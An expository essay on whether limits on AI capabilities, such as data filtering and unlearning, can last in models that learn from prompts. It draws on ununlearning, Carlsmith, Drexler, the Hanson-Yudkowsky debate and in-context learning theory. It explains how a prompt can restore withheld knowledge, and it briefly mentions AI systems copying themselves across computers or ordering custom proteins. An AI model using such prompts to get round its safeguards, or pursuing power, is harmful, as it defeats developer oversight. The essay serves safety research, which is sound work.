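# General learning ability and the durability of limits on AI capabilities

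## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes try to make a system safer by withholding knowledge or skills from it. According to one argument, such a limit cannot last if the system has general learning ability, which is the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills across many subjects. Someone can later supply whatever the developer withheld, even in a prompt, without changing the model itself.

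The limits discussed here are selective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a typical aim, which is a model that can help with biology research but cannot help anyone synthesise a biological weapon. They use the term capability shaping for reducing unwanted capabilities without harming wanted ones. Teaching a model to refuse is different, because the model still has the knowledge and a user who finds the right wording may get it out. A capability limit is meant to leave the model without that knowledge.

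Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A capability limit withholds some particular knowledge or skill from an AI system.
2. The system has general learning ability, and what it can learn includes the thing withheld.
3. Material from which the system could learn that thing will reach it sooner or later.
4. So the limit lasts only until the material arrives.

The second half of premise 2 matters as much as the first. A system can be good at learning many subjects and still fail to learn this one, or fail to learn it from the available material. Premise 3 is about the world outside the model, specifically whether the material exists in writing, who has it, and whether anyone gives it to the system. "Learn" in premise 2 must also refer to the same ability the limit was meant to prevent. If a developer wanted to keep a model from doing something expertly, a model that learns to do it badly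 has not got past the limit.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made a version of this argument for language models in *UnUnlearning*. They concluded that developers cannot rely on removing knowledge from a model and must also check its inputs and outputs.

### What a language model learns, and when

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

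Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model learns about chess or French only as a by-product of predicting text about chess and text in French. That knowledge is spread across the weights, so a developer cannot just open the file and delete a subject.

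Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model, usually for a particular task and with far less text than the original training. The changes last until someone trains the model again.

A model's context is the text it receives when someone uses it, such as instructions, the user's question, documents and search results. The model computes its answer from the context and the weights together. Ordinary use does not change the weights, and the context is lost when the conversation ends.

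In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context, with no change to the weights. The term comes from the GPT-3 work, though the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 with showing that one model might do many tasks without any update. Before then, the usual method was to fine-tune on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead gave GPT-3 the task in the prompt and kept the weights fixed in all three settings they tested. The prompt held only an instruction in the zero-shot setting, an instruction and one demonstration in the one-shot setting, and typically 10 to 100 demonstrations in the few-shot setting, as many as would fit into a context of 2,048 tokens. A few-shot prompt for translation might list English sentences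 with their French versions and end with an English sentence alone, so that the model produces the French when it continues the text.

Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, it uses those skills to adapt to a task while reading a prompt. They left open whether the demonstrations in the prompt teach the model something new or only help it identify which of its existing skills to use, and they thought the answer could vary from task to task. Defining nonsense words seemed to them like learning from scratch, while translation clearly drew on pretraining.

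This matters for limits on capabilities because, if a prompt can only pick out skills that a model already has, premise 2 is false of anything the developer actually withheld. Some later definitions assume the stronger reading. Shumailov and colleagues define in-context learning as generalising to tasks that were absent from the training data. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, also include patterns the model never saw in training, though they add that the mechanisms remain largely unknown. The broader definition given above is safer because it covers both readings and leaves experiments to decide between them.

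Most models have fixed weights, though some researchers are working on models that change as they read. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a test of "fast weights", which update as the model reads a long document in chunks. The model must then answer questions with only the end of the document in its context, so anything it retains from earlier must come from the updated weights. In such a system, the distinction between reading and fine-tuning is less clear. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thought unwanted new capabilities were easier to prevent when weights stay fixed, but a model with fixed weights can still gain capabilities through in-context learning.

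### Withholding knowledge and taking it out

Data filtering removes text on a subject before training, so that the model never learns it. The filter is typically a smaller model that classifies text. It can remove whole documents or, as in Rathi and Radford's method, single tokens inside otherwise harmless documents. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford argue that once a model has gained a capability in pretraining, removing it is extremely hard.

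In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the text and also adjust the weights at intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. They are concerned with models whose weights are public, which anyone can fine-tune, and they judge a limit by how much fine-tuning it takes to recover the knowledge. This is a more modest idea of durability than the one in step 4. Such a limit increases the fine-tuning needed to recover the missing knowledge, and a large enough increase may be all a developer needs.

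Shumailov and colleagues base their argument on a model that never trained on a subject, because that is the best result unlearning could produce. If the context can give even that model knowledge of the subject, imperfect removal is no safer. They call this process ununlearning, and the term covers knowledge a model never had as well as knowledge it lost.

They also use "knowledge" broadly, for any information available to the model, whether in its weights, in its context or in a store it can search. Filtering the pretraining text limits only the first of these sources. Researchers use closed-book tests, in which the model answers from its weights alone, and open-book tests, in which the relevant text is in its context. A poor closed-book score shows at most that the limit worked on the weights.

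### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished having a skill from being able to acquire one. He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. He objected that AI research measured skill, which is only the output of this process. Given unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a task with a system that may be unable to learn anything else. Skill at chess is a sign of general ability in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in a chess program.

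Chollet was not writing about limits, but if high skill is poor evidence of an ability to learn, then low skill is also poor evidence that the ability is missing. A model that fails every question on a subject filtered out of its training data might still learn the subject from a few pages.

His formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen snapshot of what the system can do at one task. In one of his examples, the system is a procedure for training a game-playing network, and the skill program is the trained network. In these terms, a capability limit damages or leaves out a skill program but does not change the system that produces skill programs. In the game example, only people with the necessary computers and data can run that system. In-context learning, if it is learning, puts some of the ability to produce skill programs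 inside the finished network. A user with only a text box could then undo a limit, which is why prompts are so prominent in the argument.

The argument does not require Chollet's definition to be the right account of intelligence. He allowed that others may be valid, and the commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition risks being tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzles that the tests built on it measure aptitude for those puzzles. This objection matters more for premise 2, which needs a system that can learn the particular thing withheld. A system could score well on those tests without being able to learn contract law from a textbook.

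The definition does contribute the idea that learning comes in degrees. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest in the series of tests that Chollet began, measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment it hasn't seen before. Models can also differ in how easily they learn knowledge that was withheld from them. One model might recover a subject from a single page, while another might need a thousand worked examples and a round of fine-tuning. Neither limit is permanent, but the second is much harder to overcome.

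### A board game without its rules

Nine men's morris is an old board game for two. Each player has nine pieces, called men, and the board has 24 points joined by lines. The players take turns placing their men and, once all the men are down, sliding them along the lines to neighbouring points. A player who gets three men in a row along a line forms a mill and takes one of the opponent's men. A player who has only two men left, or who cannot move, loses.

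Suppose a developer removes every trace of this game from a model, including the rules, diagrams, recorded games, and passing mentions in novels. If a user asks how many men each player has, the model can only guess. The user then pastes a two-page rulebook into the context.

A model given the written rules of nine men's morris can immediately report that each player has nine men, that the board has 24 points, and that a player reduced to two men loses. This barely counts as learning, because the answers are in the text and a search box could find the same lines.

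Procedures require more of the model. To make a legal move, it must work out which of its pieces have a free neighbouring point, whether a slide would close a mill and, if so, which enemy piece it may take. The rulebook cannot show every position, so the model has to apply the rules to boards it has never seen. A capable model could plausibly do this from the first turn, using abilities the filter did not remove, such as following instructions and keeping track of a board described in words. A broader filter that removed every board game, and with them most writing about turns and pieces, would leave the model less related knowledge to use.

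Playing well takes practice as well as knowledge of the rules. Experienced players try to arrange two mills that share a piece, so that each time they slide that piece across, they close one of the mills and take an opponent's piece. This follows from the rules, but a beginner who has just read them will rarely see it coming. The model might find the trick by calculating ahead, or carry over habits from chess, which the developer left in. Or, like people, it might need a few hundred games against a stronger player. It can practise only as many games as fit in one context, and after that someone has to fine-tune it.

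The borders between facts, procedures and practised skill are not fixed. Once a strategy guide describes the double mill, for example, that piece of practised skill becomes a procedure that a model can read. How long a limit on a skill lasts therefore depends partly on how much of the skill people have written down.

Whether the limit on nine men's morris has failed depends on the developer's aim. If the aim was a model with no knowledge of the rules, one prompt containing the rulebook was enough to defeat the limit. If the aim was a model that could not beat a good club player, the limit may hold even after a user supplies the rulebook, and perhaps the strategy guide too. The limit also returns with each new conversation, so the next user has to supply the rulebook again, whereas the effects of fine-tuning persist.

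### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 can be false even when a model fails questions about a subject, because the model may still hold traces of it, and a filter can miss passages. A prompt that seems to restore the knowledge may then only uncover what was already there. Experiments on models with filtered pretraining text, or on models that researchers tried to make unlearn a subject, test this premise directly. Studies that use a language or game supposedly absent from training rely on the premise without testing it, so their conclusions depend on how well the researchers checked that it was absent.

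Most of the evidence concerns premise 2. Theoretical work on in-context learning examines whether, and within what bounds, a network with fixed weights can learn from a prompt. Researchers test whether a model can use facts and procedures in bulk by giving it a grammar book and a word list for a language it has seen little of. Tests with unfamiliar code and invented games mainly concern procedures. Developers can also try to make the premise false, either by building specialised systems that are each competent in one narrow range of tasks or by working on the learning itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes the second approach and examines whether a released model that stays useful for everything else can still acquire a designated capability from separate data that arrives later.

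Premise 3 is the least suited to laboratory testing. Models' ability to learn tools from documentation is relevant to it as well as to premise 2, because manuals are the sort of text that reaches a model in ordinary work, without anyone trying to undo a limit. Controls on what a system may read are attempts to make premise 3 false. Experiments on filtered models come closest to testing the whole argument, but they provide little evidence about premise 3 when the experimenters put the missing text into the prompt themselves.

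## General learners and specialised systems: the case on each side

A developer who doubts that limits on a general learner can last could choose not to build one. Carlsmith considered this option in 2021 while estimating the risk that advanced AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. He discussed how people might control a system's objectives, its capabilities, and its circumstances, meaning the options and incentives it faces. Most safety research deals with objectives, but Carlsmith thought that controlling capabilities could help too, since people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system. Such a system would also find it harder to get and keep power, and so would have more reason to cooperate.

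### Narrow systems and the pressure towards general ones

People discussing AI risk often assume a single system that can perform, or learn to perform, a very wide variety of tasks. Carlsmith pointed out that developers could instead automate a wide range of tasks by building a separate system for each. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seemed to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

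Narrow systems are also commercially attractive. Developers can optimise them more heavily for one function, which is why the best separate torch and camera are better than those in a phone. Companies already divide labour among specialists, and Carlsmith expected that developers could tailor an AI system to a particular task much more closely than anyone can tailor a person.

He then gave reasons to favour general systems. Employers value some people, such as chief executives, generals and personal assistants, for their breadth. A factory owner who changes the product would rather not buy new robots each time. One general system can take fewer resources to create and store than several narrow ones. A job that needs several skills is easier to give to one assistant than to separate programs for email, scheduling and travel. Well-coordinated separate programs can together act as a fairly general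 system, which might have an ability that the developer withheld from each program.

The way developers build AI may push in the same direction. In *AGI safety from first principles*, a series of essays from 2020, Ngo contrasted two approaches. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful and general resource that engineers still have to fit to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system generalises from previous experience, so it can understand a new task with little or no training on it. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar contrast between animals and people. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a person who has seen both can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

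Carlsmith drew on Ngo to argue that the task-based approach may not work for some tasks. Nobody has thousands of comparable examples of how to design a good railway system or run a company well, so developers may be unable to train a system directly on such work. They might instead have to train a general model and then fine-tune it, as OpenAI did when it adapted GPT-3 to coding.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses limiting an AI system's intellectual faculties or the information it can access. Carlsmith credits Bostrom with the idea that general-purpose agents that can learn almost any new task very efficiently may be the most efficient route to widespread automation. He adds that such agents could later become quite specialised.

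That addition weakens the safety case for specialisation. A chess program that can only ever play chess has no general learning ability to exploit. A general model fine-tuned to answer insurance questions may look equally narrow to customers, but it may still be able to learn other subjects. The argument about limits applies fully to the insurance model and hardly at all to the chess program. If Bostrom is right about efficiency, most specialised products could be fine-tuned general models.

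Keeping a system narrow also limits only some kinds of harm. Carlsmith noted that a system highly skilled at hacking could copy itself across many computers, and one skilled at science could design a new virus. Developers would have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, so any safety strategy that depends on keeping them limited risks becoming obsolete. He considered using limited systems to help devise a strategy that works for stronger ones, but warned that this might fail because the limited systems might not have an adequate plan either.

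### Why fixed weights do not fix capabilities

Carlsmith treated preventing a system from gaining new capabilities as a separate problem from choosing which ones it starts with. He imagined a man who learns to hack into bank accounts and is then more likely to consider plans that involve stealing from them. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well before it acquired a skill might behave differently afterwards, so its developers may need to control how much its inputs improve its capabilities.

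He thought this seemed easier if the weights stay fixed. People may also want systems that remember earlier events and learn while they work. He expected the future capabilities of such systems to be hard to predict and control, especially if nobody understands them well.

In-context learning weakens the point about fixed weights. A model's weights and context together determine the probabilities for the next token. If the weights are fixed, the same context always produces the same probabilities, so a developer's tests remain valid for the contexts the developer tried. But the same weights can produce a poor answer to a question alone and a good one when the context also includes a manual. The developer has fixed a rule for responding to any context, including contexts that contain instructions the model has never seen.

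Carlsmith's point still partly holds. Keeping a model's weights fixed rules out new capabilities from fine-tuning, and any the model gains from its context, unlike those from fine-tuning, do not outlast the conversation. If users send their requests through the developer's computers, the developer can also read what goes into the context, which gives it some chance to monitor capabilities gained that way.

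A simple form of memory makes even this less secure. Suppose a program writes notes on what worked and loads them into the context of the next conversation. The system then remembers previous events and mixes working with learning, as Carlsmith feared, though its weights never change. Anyone assessing what it can do has to test the model together with its notes, which will keep changing.

Carlsmith distinguished between capabilities that a system gains from its inputs and those that designers add by other means, such as further training or more computing power. His safety standard covers only inputs, but it covers every physically possible input. It therefore covers a manual in a prompt but not a stranger's fine-tuning of a downloaded model, although both could overcome the same limit on a model's capabilities.

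He claimed that fixed weights seem to make control easier, that systems that learn on the job could be difficult to control, and that general learners may be the efficient way to automate work. He did not conclude from this that a limit on a general learner must fail. A developer could accept all three claims and still expect a particular limit to last long enough to be useful.

### Systems that do not learn on the job

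In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the fullest case for keeping learning and work apart. He objected that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. They refer to what a competent human adult can do, while people often use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to learn. He argued that in AI the two are separable "in principle and practice", and that the distinction is crucial to understanding how people might control AI.

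Chollet had also separated skill from the ability to acquire it, but his aim was to measure intelligence better. Drexler proposed a different way of organising AI, which he called comprehensive AI services. In this model, research and development produces AI systems, which provide services by performing tasks. Learning happens during development. In Drexler's example of self-driving vehicles, one central learning process can use the experience of many vehicles to improve the driving of all of them, so no car has to learn alone as a human driver does.

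*Why intelligence isn't a thing*, a later essay on Drexler's blog, describes how developers can train systems on filtered data from many places, control what the systems learn, and test them before deploying them. Under these conditions, a capability limit on a deployed service would be fairly secure, because the service would learn nothing from its users. New material would have to go back through development, where someone could refuse it.

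Drexler thought an AI service could be safe even if it had broad knowledge. Machine translation improves with extensive knowledge of the world, and its developers train it on open-ended collections of text. He argued that developers can confine such a system to translation without restricting what it knows. Unlike data filtering, this limits the system's task and leaves its knowledge in place. It depends on the system being unable to use that knowledge for anything else.

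He also doubted that general-purpose agents would offer "compelling value". People want particular things done, and he thought developers could best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. He did expect general learning techniques to advance. In the talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he predicted that developers would use improvements in fast and general learning to produce an ever broader range of services, eventually including the development of new services.

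A modern language model is hard to fit into this division. Its developer can stop training it on the day of release, which separates learning from use in Drexler's sense. But the model may still pick up a procedure from a document, because it reads the document the same way it reads the user's question. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the release of GPT-4, Drexler continued to present general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That may describe how companies assemble products from language models, but it doesn't change the individual model's ability to learn from a prompt.

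His separation works better when the input is narrow. A user has no way to teach chemistry to a program that takes a photograph of a cell and returns one of twelve labels. Users can try to teach a service that accepts free text, and how much it can learn that way has to be measured.

The service that develops new services creates another difficulty. If one service cannot do something, a person could ask the development service for one that can, so the collection as a whole has general learning ability even if no deployed part of it does. Drexler accepted that comprehensive services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents, and Carlsmith's remark about coordinated specialists raises the same concern. In Drexler's arrangement, though, anyone who wants a new capability has to request it at one point, where people can review the request. The limit then depends on who controls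 development, and it might last a long time if they control it well.

### Is knowledge the slow part?

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to think that even a system that can learn would take some time to gain capabilities it lacks. It comes from his long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of a 2011 debate. They disagreed about how much of a system's ability comes from what it knows, though neither was discussing whether developers could withhold knowledge.

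They put this as a choice between architecture, the basic design of a mind or program, and content, everything it has accumulated. For Hanson, content meant knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared a mind to New York City. A planner could design a better layout and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from great numbers of people doing specific things. He said employees are useful mainly because they have learned a particular job through practice and from other people's experience, and that abstract cleverness is worth much less.

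Hanson relied mainly on the example of Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. It improved for a time and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that it had run out of knowledge to work with, and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible. He held that a machine that starts out knowing hardly anything will stay far behind human civilisation unless it can inherit what people already know.

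Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson answered that the test was unfair, because replacing every word a person speaks or hears would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

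Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees have much the same brain areas as people and grow up learning things people do not, yet this does not make them better than people at any branch of science. He thought a modest change in design had allowed humans to produce knowledge enormously faster than evolution could. He argued that it was not enough for Hanson to claim that minds require content: "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content." Science seemed to him to be such a trick, because chemists and biologists use the same experimental method and develop their special skills afterwards. He added that a sufficiently good learner would not need to rediscover human knowledge, because it could get it from the Internet.

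Hanson replied that the human advantage came mainly from language, which let people pass on discoveries and add to them. He added that chimpanzees are intelligent enough for many simple human jobs but are of little use in them because they will not take orders. Science, he argued, needed large numbers of people communicating with one another but no change in the brain. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

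Experience with language models does not clearly favour either Hanson or Yudkowsky. In 2008 Hanson expected programs that could use Cyc's organised database to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, while Yudkowsky did not assume this. Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, which counts against Hanson. Yudkowsky has since said he was surprised by how simple the design of systems that generalise could be. However, a commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a discussion of whose predictions did better, judged Hanson right about human content, because the systems causing the most excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly created no new knowledge.

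The two categories are also hard to apply to such systems. Issawiki's *Architecture*, an entry in a personal wiki about AI, considers a simple learning algorithm that becomes capable only after a great deal of computing and experience. A language model is a system of this kind, with a simple design but a vast amount of learned content. Pretraining is the slow accumulation of content that Hanson described, but a developer has to pay for it only once.

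Hanson's view gives less support to selective limits than it seems to, because he thought that a system learns faster the more it already knows. A model that knows all of biology except one withheld topic is very well placed to learn that topic. Lenat's plan also included a point at which the system would know enough to read for itself, and a capable language model may have passed it. The content view gives better support to a very broad limit that leaves out whole sciences, and better still to one that covers knowledge nobody has written down. A laboratory procedure may have a manual, but what technicians learned from watching it fail fifty times is often not written down.

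### Questions that experiments could answer

Much of the disagreement is about how far a system can get by reading. Hanson's account of how employees become useful suggests that documents alone should bring a capable system only part of the way, and that it would also need practice and other people's experience. Yudkowsky's account suggests that a good enough learner would need very little beyond the text. Researchers can test this by giving a model documents on a subject it does not know and comparing its performance with that of people who have worked in the subject. A test that only asks the model to repeat facts from the documents would not distinguish between the two views, since both men would expect the model to pass.

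In 2011 Yudkowsky pointed out that computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second and neurons at about two hundred. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would go through a year of thought in 31 seconds. An audience member objected that a machine trying to make money on the world's stock exchanges would still have to work at their pace, and that building factories is slow however fast the builder thinks. Yudkowsky replied that a fast enough mind would find quicker routes, such as ordering custom proteins from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. The relevant measure for a capability limit is the time and effort a system needs to use new material competently once it arrives. This may take seconds if a rulebook is enough, or months if the system needs trial and error in the physical world. A developer may be content to wait that long.

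It is also uncertain whether useful systems can work without general learning, as Drexler's model requires of deployed services. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo later suggested that there is a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a high level of abstraction. If so, developers who want broad competence may also get some general learning ability, even if they don't want it.

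Customers may also want general learning ability. An insurance company that buys a language model expects it to follow the company's claims handbook, which the model never saw in training. The company could fine-tune the model every time the handbook changes, but pasting the new version into the context costs much less. A model that could not learn from the handbook would be safer if someone pasted in a manual for something dangerous, but the company would have little reason to buy it. How much usefulness a developer must give up for that safety depends on whether anyone can make a model worse at learning from dangerous manuals without making it worse at learning from ordinary ones.

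## What theory says about learning from a prompt

Different subjects share many ideas, so it is hard to stop a model from learning one subject while leaving it able to learn the rest. Shumailov and colleagues base their argument about ununlearning on this overlap. They leave aside unlearning for privacy, which aims to remove one person's data.

### Removing a concept and keeping its parts

They start with a model, M, and some knowledge that its developer has decided to forbid, X̂. An unlearning method takes both and produces a new model, M̂, that lacks the forbidden knowledge. They argue that a user can then bring the knowledge back with a prompt, so that

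M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

The left side is the original model's output on the forbidden subject. The right side is the output of the unlearned model, M̂, on the same subject when the user adds the prompt. The two are roughly equal, even though the prompt does not change M̂'s weights.

To explain why such a prompt should exist, they divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine axioms. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

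Suppose the developer forbids the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly from a model. The model still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it still has "cat". A user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and this would work just as well on a model that had never come across the word "tiger". The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues describe the same conflict for a developer who wants a model to help with school chemistry essays but not with making bombs.

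They also point out that it is hard to foresee what a model can infer from a combination of harmless facts, so a developer may not know which axioms matter.

The paper presents an argument and two diagrams but no experiment, so it includes no measurement of how close the two sides of the formula are for a real model. Its stated conditions are that the model can reason and still knows enough of the underlying chemistry. The paper also notes that some tasks are "not perfectly solvable from descriptions alone".

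The tiger is also a favourable example, because in this small world there is nothing more to know about tigers than their definition. Nobody can work out the size of a real tiger's litter from "big", "striped" and "cat", so the user would have to put it in the prompt. A short prompt is enough when the withheld knowledge follows from what the model still has. Otherwise the user has to find most of that knowledge elsewhere and include it in the prompt. The formula covers both cases because it places no limit on the prompt, so even a prompt that listed the answer to every forbidden question would satisfy it.

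### What a prompt can do in principle

A result about computation rules out that sort of cheating. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models, and a computable function is any rule for turning inputs into outputs that a computer program could carry out, such as multiplying two numbers or listing the legal moves in a board game.

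The same transformer is used for every function, and the same prompt is used for every input to a given function. The transformer has a finite number of weights, so it cannot have memorised all of the infinitely many functions. The prompt is also finite, and there can be infinitely many inputs, so it has to contain a method for computing the function rather than a list of answers.

Their proof shows how to write the prompt. They designed a simple imaginary computer with two tapes, each a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a pointer to one cell on each tape. Its programs are lists of very basic instructions. The following program, for example, moves the pointer right along the first tape until it reaches a 0:

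0. Move one cell to the right.
1. If this cell holds 1, go back to instruction 0.
2. Stop.

Programs of this kind can compute anything that any computer can. The prompt is the program, written in a fixed set of symbols, and the transformer runs it step by step, writing a record as it goes. It needs this record, called a chain of thought. Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer without one cannot tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A program that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer needs at most roughly t × log t written steps, so the record need not be much longer than the computation.

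The transformer in the proof is like a computer's processor, which stays the same while its owner loads different programs. The owner of a computer sold without a spreadsheet program can install one. If every language model worked this way, no developer could limit what a model computes by leaving things out of its weights.

The theorem does not show this about real models. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer's weights, whereas developers get a model's weights by training it to predict text. Nothing in the proof implies that training produces weights that can run any program reliably. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. Finally, a long computation needs a long record, which may exceed a real model's maximum context length.

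The theorem also assumes that someone already has the program. Any competent programmer can write one that lists the legal moves in a board game, but nobody knows how to write one that captures the unwritten know-how of laboratory technicians, even if such a program and a corresponding prompt exist. The transformer in the proof only follows instructions; it does not discover a method from examples or work one out from a textbook. So the theorem refutes the claim that fixed weights must limit a model to a fixed set of functions, but it is not evidence that a user could teach a particular model a particular subject.

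### Weighing the evidence for a rule

When a prompt contains examples instead of a program, the model has to infer the rule from them. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that it does so by implicit Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference updates beliefs by starting with a prior, which is how probable each hypothesis seemed beforehand, and adjusting it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the new evidence.

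In this account, every document has an underlying concept, such as the usual order of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. To predict text well, a model has to work out which concept a document follows. A prompt might consist of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents don't jump between people like this, but each example still fits the biography pattern, so the model infers that concept and continues with "Polish". The examples show the model which of its existing concepts to use, without teaching it anything about Marie Curie.

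Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this process makes the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows. Two of these conditions are that the concept behind the prompt is distinct enough from the alternatives and that it is among the concepts in the pretraining text, with a prior above zero.

Some arithmetic shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a model initially gives a new rule odds of one to a million, and a prompt contains examples that follow the rule. Each example ends in one of four labels. The rule always predicts the correct label, while without the rule all four labels are equally likely. Each example is therefore four times more likely if the rule holds, so it multiplies the odds by four. After five examples, the odds are still only about one to a thousand. After ten, they are about even, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. After fifteen, they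 are about a thousand to one in favour.

If the prior is zero, however, the odds stay at zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

Suppose data filtering reduces the prior odds of a rule from one in a million to one in a billion. If each example is four times likelier under the rule, a user then needs about fifteen examples to reach even odds, only five more than before. In this account, making a rule a thousand times less plausible is a weak defence against clear examples, but a stronger one against ambiguous examples. If each example were only 1.1 times likelier under the rule, a user would need about 145 examples to overcome odds of one in a million. If a limit set the prior to exactly zero, no number of examples in a prompt could overcome it.

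Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts, then gave a transformer prompts based on five random concepts that had not been in the training text. In-context learning failed. They suggested, however, that if a concept consists of separate parts, such as meaning and grammar, a model might handle a new combination of parts it has already learned. The tiger would then have a small prior instead of zero, since the model would still have learned "big", "striped" and "cat". The ununlearning argument holds only if withheld subjects are also new combinations of parts the model has learned.

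Nobody can look up the prior a real model gives to a subject. *GPT-3* and its successors did not learn from five well-defined concepts, and the proof assumes a model that fits its pretraining text perfectly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, treating a model's output as inference over hidden concepts.

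### Learning beyond the training tasks

A trained network may also learn more than the ideal Bayesian learner would. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a known number of training tasks. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers. Each example gave eight inputs and one output. The output was the sum of each input times its matching hidden number, plus random noise. A small transformer saw a series of up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it.

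They compared the transformer with two mathematical methods. One was the best possible method for someone who knows that every problem comes from the list of training tasks, and so gives any other task a prior probability of zero. The other was ridge regression, a standard method that in this setting is best for someone who thinks the hidden numbers could be anything.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method that knew only the list, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of additional training on the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, it made the transformer rely more on the list. Above it, the transformer got better at new tasks and eventually did about as well on them as ridge regression.

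This is surprising because the transformer would have scored better in training by sticking to the tasks on the list. By the Bayesian account, it should have given any other task zero probability, yet it learned such tasks from a few examples. The threshold also rose slowly, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight hidden numbers to 65,000 for 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of hidden numbers.

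Kernel methods, an older and mathematically simpler family of learning techniques, behave in a related way. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, as the amount of data grows, they first learn the average of the training tasks, then a general solution that also works on new tasks, and finally the training tasks themselves. In this case, more data can undo the general solution.

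Raventós and colleagues were unsure how far their result applies to language, because nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. If it does apply, removing one subject from the pretraining text would leave nearly all of the variety that lets a model learn new tasks. But every new task in the experiment was the same kind of problem as the training tasks, with different numbers. The experiment therefore did not test a filter that removes a whole kind of task, which might have a much greater effect.

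### Recognising a task and learning one

Brown and colleagues wondered whether the demonstrations in GPT-3's prompts taught it new tasks or only helped it identify familiar ones. Later researchers separated these effects by changing the labels on the demonstrations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes tests on 12 models in which random labels lowered accuracy only slightly. If random labels do so little harm, the models can't be learning much from correct labels.

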